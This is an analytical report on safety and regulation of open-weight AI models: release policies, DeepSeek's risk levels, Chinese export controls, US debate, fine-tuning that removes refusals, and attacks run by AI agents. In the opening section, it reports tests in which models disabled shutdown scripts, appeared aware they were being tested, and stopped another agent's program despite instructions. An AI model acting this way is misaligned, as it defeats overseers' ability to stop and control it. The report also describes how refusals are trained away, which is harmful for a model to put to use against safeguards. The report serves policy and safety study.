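| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told to allow shutdown | 2% of tests |

Concordia AI's figures are the closest available comparison between a hosted model and a downloaded one, but the figures with and without guardrails both come from tests through an online interface, so the test without guardrails is only a proxy for a private copy. Faisal says the guardrails were DeepSeek's, but Concordia AI does not specify whose they were in its summary.

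Chance could account for some of the 28-point difference, and Faisal notes that the public summary does not give the number of cases. With 50 cases in each condition, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points. With 20 cases in each, it would be about 26 points, almost as large as the difference.

Faisal also reports signs in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs that V4 Pro noticed it was being tested. The model might have behaved better because it expected to be watched, or it might have disabled the script more readily because it thought the shutdown was part of a puzzle. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results for this reason, and Fangcun AI gives a similar warning about its own results. The 40% and 39% figures are therefore poor estimates of how often these models would resist shutdown in normal use.

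Fangcun AI's results suggest that much of the behaviour depends on what the operator says. V4.1 Flash usually allowed the shutdown when told to, so it may otherwise have treated the software as an obstacle to its task rather than as an instruction. That only partly excuses the model, since an operator who installs shutdown software has made their wishes fairly clear. However, in another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory even though Fangcun AI had told it not to interfere.

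The 39% also shows that using a model through its developer's service does not guarantee good behaviour. This matters because V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens. Operators can lower the risk by telling the model to allow shutdown, but each of them has to remember to do so.

Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun AI's chief scientist, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that training alone cannot keep models safe, and that they also need external monitoring while they run. Fangcun AI has a commercial interest in this view because it plans products in the area, but Concordia AI's figures support it. Webster points out that the hardware to run one of the largest models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Many users of these models will therefore rely on a host that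 could provide such monitoring.

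## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights. If tests before publication show that the model helps with attacks, the developer can retrain it, and everyone who downloads it will get the retrained version. After publication, the developer can still offer a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a rule from a model hub, the developer or a government can affect every copy.

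A developer that holds back a harmless model for three months deprives users of it for that time, but a developer that publishes a dangerous one can't take it back. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) points out that nobody can revoke a download, limit how fast a model runs on someone else's hardware, or restore safeguards in a copy they don't control.

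This difference is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing it, but it doesn't show that developers should never publish. Delay also has drawbacks, especially for users who can't send their data to an outside company. It is useful only if the developer might learn something that would change the decision or if defenders can use the time to prepare.

### How a developer can decide

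A careful developer first tests the model as a stranger would run it, without the safeguards of a hosted service. It then has to estimate what a capable misuser could turn the model into. Someone with the weights can train away its refusals, fine-tune it on specialist material, connect it to hacking tools and let it attempt a task hundreds of times. The unmodified model's test results are therefore only a lower limit on what it could help people do. To get closer to the upper limit, the developer has to make these changes itself and test how dangerous the model becomes.

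Next comes a comparison with what misusers already have, such as other open-weight models, search engines and existing hacking programs. The difference is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the weights, delay their release, reduce a dangerous capability or withhold the weights. A delay can give defenders time to repair weaknesses. For example, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Ding and Anderson in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Reducing a capability might mean leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data, which could also make the model less useful to defenders. If the developer withholds the weights, it can still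 sell access through its own servers, where it can use every service safeguard.

### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

The clearest public example of this procedure is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the tests. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats while it could browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

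In OpenAI's tests, the resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss possibly added a little biological capability but did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI wrote that these results contributed to its decision to publish.

The comparison with o3 matters because it doesn't depend on what other developers have published. If existing open-weight models had already been very dangerous, gpt-oss might have exceeded OpenAI's "High" level while adding little to the risk. The evidence is weaker because of its date, since OpenAI measured what its own staff could extract from the model in mid-2025, and people can still download the same weights and apply newer training methods and tools. A developer should therefore require test results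 to fall below its danger level by some margin.

### The rising baseline

Marginal risk has a serious weakness when developers use it as their only test. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 30% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and every developer considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than 3 points. After ten such releases, the best open-weight model solves 60%. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model added little, although together they doubled the success rate. (The numbers are invented.)

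The baseline rises because the rule allows small steps above it, or because one developer ignores the rule. The second problem is worse, since a single careless release immediately raises the baseline for all the careful developers. A fixed limit would prevent both. If developers also agreed not to publish any model that solved more than 50% of the tasks, they could not publish the seventh model in the example, which would solve 51%.

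Supporters of open release reply, with good reason, that a developer can't undo the release of earlier models. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one prevents very little harm, but users still lose its benefits. Defences can also improve as the baseline rises, partly because defenders use the same models. Hugging Face, for instance, used an open-weight model to analyse the July attack on its own systems after closed models had refused to help. On this view, a model that scores 60% on the hacking tasks next year might cause less harm than one that scores 30% does today.

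The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether developers influence each other's decisions. If a rival will publish an equally strong model next week regardless, marginal risk is the right measure for a single release. But if each developer publishes because it expects the others to, their expectations help cause the releases they treat as inevitable. Marginal risk works best for a developer well behind the strongest open-weight models, and worst for the few companies that keep setting the baseline.

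### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek is one of those companies, and on 3 December 2026 it published a policy that uses a moving comparison and fixed limits. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the policy's four risk areas as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Concordia AI had tested V4 Pro 0813 in the same areas in August.

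DeepSeek assigns each unreleased model to one of three levels in each area. The "red lines" in the table are risk levels the company considers unacceptable.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies offer through controlled services | Analyse the red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
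| L3 | At least equal to those frontier models | Also show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and keep written records |

At L2, DeepSeek must also consider publishing in stages, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin at L3, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's capabilities, as Inc. Russia reports.

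Under DeepSeek's policy, approval to offer a model through the website or to other companies' software does not permit the company to publish the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). A customer might be able to use a new model on DeepSeek's servers but not download it. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek must test every model it intends to publish in all four areas without service safeguards. This rule is sensible because Concordia AI's August tests had shown how much V4 Pro's safety depended on guardrails.

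Testing without service safeguards is still less demanding than OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, because it shows only how the model behaves with unaltered weights. OpenAI also tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become after malicious fine-tuning. If DeepSeek skips that step, it will underestimate the risk from anyone willing to do a little training.

The levels also have the baseline problem. Suppose a new model equals the strongest open-weight model at hacking, so DeepSeek places it in L2. If a competitor then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although nothing about it has changed. An L3 model can likewise drop to L2 when a company launches a better closed model. The red lines could offset this at L2 and L3 if DeepSeek defines them by the amount of harm rather than by comparison with rivals' models. They would help less at L1,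 where the policy requires only the ordinary safety assessment.

The choice of tests can change a model's level too. DeepSeek's own results, for example, put V4 Pro closer to the frontier than CAISI's did. Under the new policy, high scores on dangerous tasks make it harder to publish the weights. DeepSeek might therefore prefer high scores in its marketing and low ones in its risk assessment. Outsiders could check for this by comparing the two sets of results.

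The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, technical and other teams, and it may invite outside experts. The rule is therefore company policy. 刘 cautions that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep their own commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first useful evidence will be a model that DeepSeek delays or withholds under the policy.

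### China's draft export controls

A government could impose its own check before a company publishes a model's weights. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), 23 of them are AI technologies. The commerce ministry presents the controls as a way to keep AI safe and prevent its misuse.

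The draft would require an export licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Computation used in training | At least 10^26 FLOP |
| Number of weights (parameters) | At least 2 trillion |
| Capability | Among the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size threshold as applying to models trained on "important data", a category of sensitive information in Chinese law. Akin and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat such data as a separate reason for requiring a licence. Under their reading, a model with 2 trillion weights would need a licence whatever its training data.

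The computation threshold would have no immediate effect. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about China and technology, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have reached 10^26 FLOP, and that the largest used about 2 × 10^25. Four had more than 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Many Chinese models are very large but use only a small fraction of their weights for each word fragment, which reduces the computation needed.

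Developers can also choose how many weights a model has, so a company might train one just below 2 trillion to avoid the licence. The ranking condition would be harder to avoid but much less predictable. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking organisation and includes measures such as global usage, safety performance and training efficiency. A fairly weak model could meet the condition because it was popular.

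### Why publishing could be easier than selling

For open-weight models, the draft's exceptions matter more than its thresholds. The controls would not cover AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Companies publishing restricted technology as open source would be eligible for automatic licensing, which the commerce ministry says would in most cases let them export as soon as they file. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) also describes the procedure as immediate approval upon filing.

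This treatment is strange from a safety point of view. A Chinese company that sold restricted weights to one identifiable foreign customer might need an ordinary licence, even if the customer agreed to monitor how the weights were used. If the company published the same weights for everyone, it could get the licence automatically. The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy, because open publication has helped Chinese developers find users abroad. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

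The draft's rules for services are even more lenient. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app or website without an export licence, because the weights would stay with the provider. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, but a provider that owned the servers could get an automatic licence.

A separate part of the draft could restrict publication more strongly. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code if the technology met specified thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Because automatic licensing applies only to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones, the ban could stop a company from publishing a highly capable hacking model. That would depend largely on whether officials applied the ban to general-purpose models or only to specialised tools. It is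 also unclear whether a licence requirement for AI that finds software vulnerabilities would cover general-purpose models.

The consultation ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Only the temporary registration rule has taken effect, and since 16 October it has required exporters to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any of the listed technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of such a transfer, and stress that registration is not an export licence.

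At first it was less clear that a company had to register before publishing weights for everyone, since nobody signs a contract for a free download. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source release. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) supports this interpretation. It relays a report by Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet of China's state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The report appeared six days after the announcement, so registration evidently didn't delay these companies for long.

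Still, unlike the EU and California laws, the registration rule gives the Chinese government a record of exports, which companies must file before they release the weights. The record's effect on safety depends on how officials use it. The thresholds for large models are based on size, computation and rank, and a company could satisfy an automatic procedure without showing that its model refuses to help with an attack. The draft may even encourage companies with large unreleased models to rush them out before the final rules take effect, because technology that is already public would be exempt.

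### Did the draft change what companies release?

Several Chinese companies became more cautious in November. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched a new version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The changes followed the October draft, and some are consistent with companies trying to comply with it. A model with weaker hacking skills is less likely to fall under the proposed ban on malicious-code technology, and a company that provides only online access avoids exporting the weights.

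The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3's security before releasing the model in August, two months before the draft appeared. A company that removes material about cyberattacks from its training data also has to decide to do so well before release, so a model released in early November may reflect choices made in the summer. However, according to etnet, officials started preparing the proposal in the first half of 2026 and consulted major companies before publishing it, so earlier changes could still have been a response to it.

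Companies also had other reasons to act. In early November, an official at China's main economic planning agency said the country intended to build security measures into AI development. CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. American companies had been restricting access to their most capable hacking models for months, even though the Chinese draft doesn't apply to them, which suggests that growing capability would have made some Chinese companies more cautious even without the draft.

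Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since it sells cloud services and customers who can't download its best model have to use it through a provider. The draft offered easy licensing for open-source releases, so fear of being refused a licence isn't an obvious reason to withhold the weights.

The draft probably contributed to the reductions in cyber capability, but nobody has shown how much. Ding and Anderson don't claim to have established the cause, and they give no measurements of how far the models' hacking abilities fell. Independent tests of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro on the same hacking tasks could at least measure the size of Moonshot's change. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well but couldn't eliminate the risk.

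### The American dispute

The United States has no comparable filing requirement for weights, and the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. In his Tech Policy Press opinion article, Mark MacCarthy calls the review voluntary only in name, since a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls or other measures. If he is right, the exclusion matters more, because it spares publishers of weights the pressure that developers of closed models face.

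MacCarthy's main argument is that deciding to publish a model's weights doesn't make the model safer. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a test because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in requiring less testing of version 1.2 just because strangers will be able to run it.

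Opponents reply that a review would be pointless, since users can remove the safeguards it checks. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This is not very persuasive, because the company behind a closed model can inspect or refuse a fine-tuning job and can block a customer who copies the model's answers on a large scale. A better answer is that a review can measure what the model does after testers have removed its safeguards, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did, and that result stays relevant after publication.

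Testing matters much more if someone can act on a bad result. Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in a July 2026 post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mishcon de Reya summarises the proposals as safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, and action against large-scale copying of models through their outputs. Smaller developers would be exempt from the tests. Anthropic did not propose banning open-weight models, although some reports suggested that it had.

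Critics object that Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if open competitors faced higher costs. The exemption for small developers partly addresses this, depending on where the threshold is set, and Mishcon de Reya argues that AI companies shouldn't set it alone. The firm also doubts that keeping weights closed would solve the problem for long, because well-funded attackers can steal weights or train their own models. Restrictions would mostly hinder less capable attackers, but that could still prevent a great deal of harm because there are presumably far more of them.

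Many technology companies took the opposite position in an open letter against regulating open-weight models. Most of the backers have a commercial interest because they do business with open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The same article cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which would put OpenAI on both sides. The White House reportedly preferred bans on particular models to a general ban.

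These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't settle the question. The most important factual disagreement is about how dangerous the models are. Mishcon de Reya thinks the case for restriction would become much stronger once models consistently exceeded human experts at hacking. Both sides could accept a testing requirement based on capability without first agreeing on when models will reach that level.

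### Could the United States require permission to publish?

A US law that required developers to get a licence before publishing weights would face a First Amendment objection, because American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require people to get the government's permission before they speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

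The closest precedent concerns encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that a mathematician's source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules for exporting it were unconstitutional. The court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The comparison with weights is also imperfect, because programmers read source code to learn how a method works and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Still, researchers do study weights, and a developer could argue that publishing them communicates a scientific result.

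Even if courts treated weights as speech, a licensing law could survive with the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove that the film wasn't protected speech. A similar system for weights might let the government hold a release for a few weeks while a judge considered the test results. A court could lift a mistaken hold, but it couldn't recall weights that a developer had already published. The government would need to have its tests ready to meet the short deadlines, and a vague fear of future misuse probably wouldn't justify a hold.

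### One model under four sets of rules

A hypothetical Chinese company is ready to publish a model with 2.4 trillion weights, trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is as good at hacking as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the best closed one. It is weaker than the best open-weight models in the other three areas that DeepSeek's policy covers. The company has adopted that policy, offers its models in Europe and California, and has never trained a larger model.

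These figures are compatible if only 95 billion of the weights are active for each token, since the rough formula for training computation then gives:

2 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 35 trillion tokens

If all 2.4 trillion weights were active, training on the same text would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table.

| Rule | Deciding fact | What the company must do | Who could stop publication |
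|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Equals the best open-weight model at hacking, so L2 | Test without service safeguards, analyse red lines, reduce risks, consider staged release and get committee approval | The company's own committee |
| Announcement 48, in force now | More than 2 trillion weights | Register before export | Nobody, through registration alone |
| Announcement 48, if adopted as drafted | More than 2 trillion weights | Obtain a licence, probably an automatic one | The Chinese authorities, in principle |
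| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights until publication | No prior approval needed, but the Commission can restrict market access |
| SB 53 | Less than 10^26 FLOP | Nothing | Nobody |

A fully open licence wouldn't exempt the company from the EU duties in the table. The company could contest the presumption of systemic risk, but matching the best open-weight model at hacking would make that difficult.

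Under the Chinese draft, the company couldn't use automatic licensing if the model's hacking ability met the thresholds for the proposed ban on malicious-code technology and officials applied that ban to general-purpose models. The model might also rank in the global top ten for some ability, but it would need a licence for its size anyway.

Changes to the model or its competitors could change which rules apply. With 1.9 trillion weights, the model would fall below the Chinese size threshold but might still need a licence because of its rank. The EU duties and the L2 classification would stay the same. With slightly more than five times the training computation, the model would be covered by SB 53, which doesn't require the state's permission to publish. If another company published a better hacking model the day before the release, this model would drop to L1 under DeepSeek's policy and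 no longer need the committee's approval.

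## What remains of a rule once the weights are public

In most published models, refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and they are easy to remove. Researchers have tried to build more durable safeguards by keeping dangerous material out of the training data and by training models to resist later changes.

### Why refusals are fragile

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later, is much shorter, and mostly changes how the model responds rather than what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, cites work that likens safety training to a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

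Undoing the refusals therefore only requires changing the model's responses back, which takes much less training than teaching it a new subject. This is cheap and requires little expertise. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone even the best safety training within dozens of steps, each a small update to the weights.

People can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless material. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records could deploy a less safe copy without noticing.

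Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. The practical goal is to make this difficult, so researchers measure a safeguard's durability by the training steps, money or data that an attacker needs to remove it.

### How many copies have lost their safeguards

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counts models on Hugging Face whose publishers deliberately removed the safeguards. It searched the site for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific publishers had posted. This produced 17,727 repositories, each holding one version of a model or a dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified them and rejected 30% as false matches. The other 12,360 appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026.

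| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models from which someone removed the safeguards | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions of those models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for training models to be harmful | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

Compression makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or home computer. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, often made by other people, since only 24% of the publishers of originals also redistributed models. Other people's accounts held about 1,800 compressed copies of one publisher's 192 originals.

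Deleting an original therefore leaves its copies in place. After 10a Labs had collected its data, an account and all 936 of its compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs concludes that such models persist because other accounts and download services also hold copies. This is very plausible, especially since some people will have saved the files privately. But 10a Labs didn't report how many of the 936 models were still available elsewhere, so the study shows that many copies exist but not how often they survive a deletion.

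The 12,360 repositories are equivalent to about 0.4% of the more than 3 million models on Hugging Face, but their share of use could be much higher or lower, because one repository may have a million users and another none. The count doesn't measure use or harm, so we can't use it to calculate persistence, the share of rule-following use in which safety behaviour survives.

The count is also uncertain. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, and a keyword search misses publishers who don't advertise what they have done. The study left out ModelScope, the Chinese hub, and private copies. Some of the models may be less compliant than their labels suggest. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which models of this kind complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

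10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The most common type was a general chatbot. Most of the projects probably have small audiences, since together they had about 11,600 stars, or about seven each, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. A project's advertised purpose also isn't evidence that anyone used it in an attack.

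The supply is growing quickly. Publishers added about 89 originals a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since been between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise in share mainly to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese models.

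Careful testing before release doesn't prevent people from removing a model's safeguards. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's pretraining data may still work after an attacker has undone its refusal training. Undoing that training doesn't restore the missing knowledge, so the attacker also has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

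O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to lack knowledge of biology that could contribute to biological threats. A program flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a warning list. The strict version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

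The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions about the excluded biology but no worse on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added to models after pretraining.

But these models were fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered comparison model once it answered 50% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. A filter that works on a small model might work less well on a much larger one, which can learn more from each relevant document that gets through.

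Later experiments suggest that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and were trained with and without proteins from viruses. One test measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. The filtered models gained 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins.

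Unfortunately, fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model this took at most about $80 of computing time. The rough formula for training computation shows how small that is in comparison with pretraining, which used about 315 billion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (315 × 10^9) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Restoring the performance took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 0.4% of that. The compute needed rose with model size, so it would probably be higher for the largest language models, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could still afford it.

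Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could undo the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models for less than $100, so the 10,000 steps are a much smaller obstacle than they appear. But this estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training texts and knows how to fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear how hard the data would be to obtain. The durability of filtering may depend more on access to that data than on computing power.

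Filtering training data doesn't always work, even before anyone tampers with the model. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests, in which a form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect the filter's details matter a great deal, but developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes results hard to compare. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers already do some basic filtering. A developer's use of filtering is therefore weak evidence that its model lacks the targeted knowledge.

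A developer could also train the model to store dangerous knowledge in a small subset of its weights, then delete those weights before publication. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models from one training process. The developer could publish the reduced version and offer the full one to trusted users on its own servers.

### What filtering cannot cover

Filtering training data can remove knowledge of a subject, but many harmful uses, such as writing a threatening letter, need no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from several experiments that filtering can produce durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets very narrow scientific topics or general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests.

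Of the four risk areas in DeepSeek's policy, filtering is therefore best suited to chemical and biological risks. It would probably do little about harmful manipulation, since a model learns to persuade from ordinary text. It would also do little about loss of control. V4 Pro, for example, needed only basic programming skills to rewrite its shutdown script.

Cyberattacks are a harder case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. This matters for the Chinese developers that reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities in November 2026. Even if those models perform worse on hacking tests at release, the experiments on biology don't show how hard it would be to restore the missing skills.

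O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the excluded biology when the prompt contained the relevant information, such as web search results. Lacking this knowledge may still handicap a model somewhat, since human experts are better than beginners at finding and judging sources. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

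### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove. In one method, the training process repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so the simulated attack makes less progress. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material while trying to leave its processing of harmless material unchanged.

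Developers of such defences often report that a model withstands adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. One step usually uses many examples, so the two figures are closer than they look. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples. Several hundred steps is still far fewer than the 10,000 steps that the filtered models withstood.

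Making a model resist tampering can also make it worse. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to test TAR, a well-known method that simulates attacks during training, because it was resource-intensive and delicate. Other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. A developer has little reason to accept that loss for a safeguard that an attacker can still remove.

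These failures probably occur partly because each method trains the model against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can choose one outside that range. Casper and colleagues suggest training against more varied attacks and starting during pretraining. They also say that later training may not be able to fully remove what a model has already learned, in which case better methods of this kind would bring only limited gains.

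Circuit breaking does have one advantage over filtering. It helped stop O'Brien and colleagues' models from using dangerous information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two. But none of the defences they tested held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information. Their attempts to teach models false information about the dangerous subjects didn't succeed at scale either.

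No developer currently knows how to make an open-weight model keep refusing after modification. Instead of requiring that, a law could more realistically require a developer to filter certain subjects, attack its own model before release, and report how much effort it took to restore the dangerous abilities. Regulators could then compare that effort with the resources of the attackers they are most worried about.

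### The case for open weights

Closed models also help attackers, so withholding weights prevents less misuse than it may seem to. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* studied logs that attackers had left behind and found that most of the attackers got AI models, including ones that run in the cloud, to comply without sophisticated techniques. The safeguards may be stronger than this sample suggests, because people who gave up after a refusal were less likely to leave evidence of an attack.

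Attackers can also steal access to closed models. In November 2026 Amazon described a campaign that stole customers' digital keys to AI services and then used those services to search for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Account checks are of limited use against attackers who use someone else's account.

Defenders and researchers also benefit from open weights. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, argues in Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike President Warns AI Models Are Learning To Evade Oversight, Act Deceptively* that defenders need the same technology as attackers. A developer can give them access without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work while keeping it from the public. But the company then decides who counts as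 a defender, and closed models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack.

Open weights also let outsiders check safety claims. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study and attack them. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says open models are often cheaper and more adaptable, increase competition and make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. It argues that restrictions on open models currently pose a greater risk than the models' effect on security. Whether this is true depends on how much harm the models do, which Cato doesn't estimate.

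### Reported attacks

The best-known recent case of misuse involves DeepSeek. In October 2026 CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, defence companies and telecom providers. The agents ran on ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out an attack on a network. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used mostly DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

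It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the group had been active inside the networks of nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised. The higher figure is an estimate that includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the group had broken in.

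AI seems mainly to have increased the speed and scale of the attacks. CrowdStrike counted more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 when a person types them. Vapor Panda was already skilled, and an operator still gave instructions during the attacks. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, a Google researcher says there is no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

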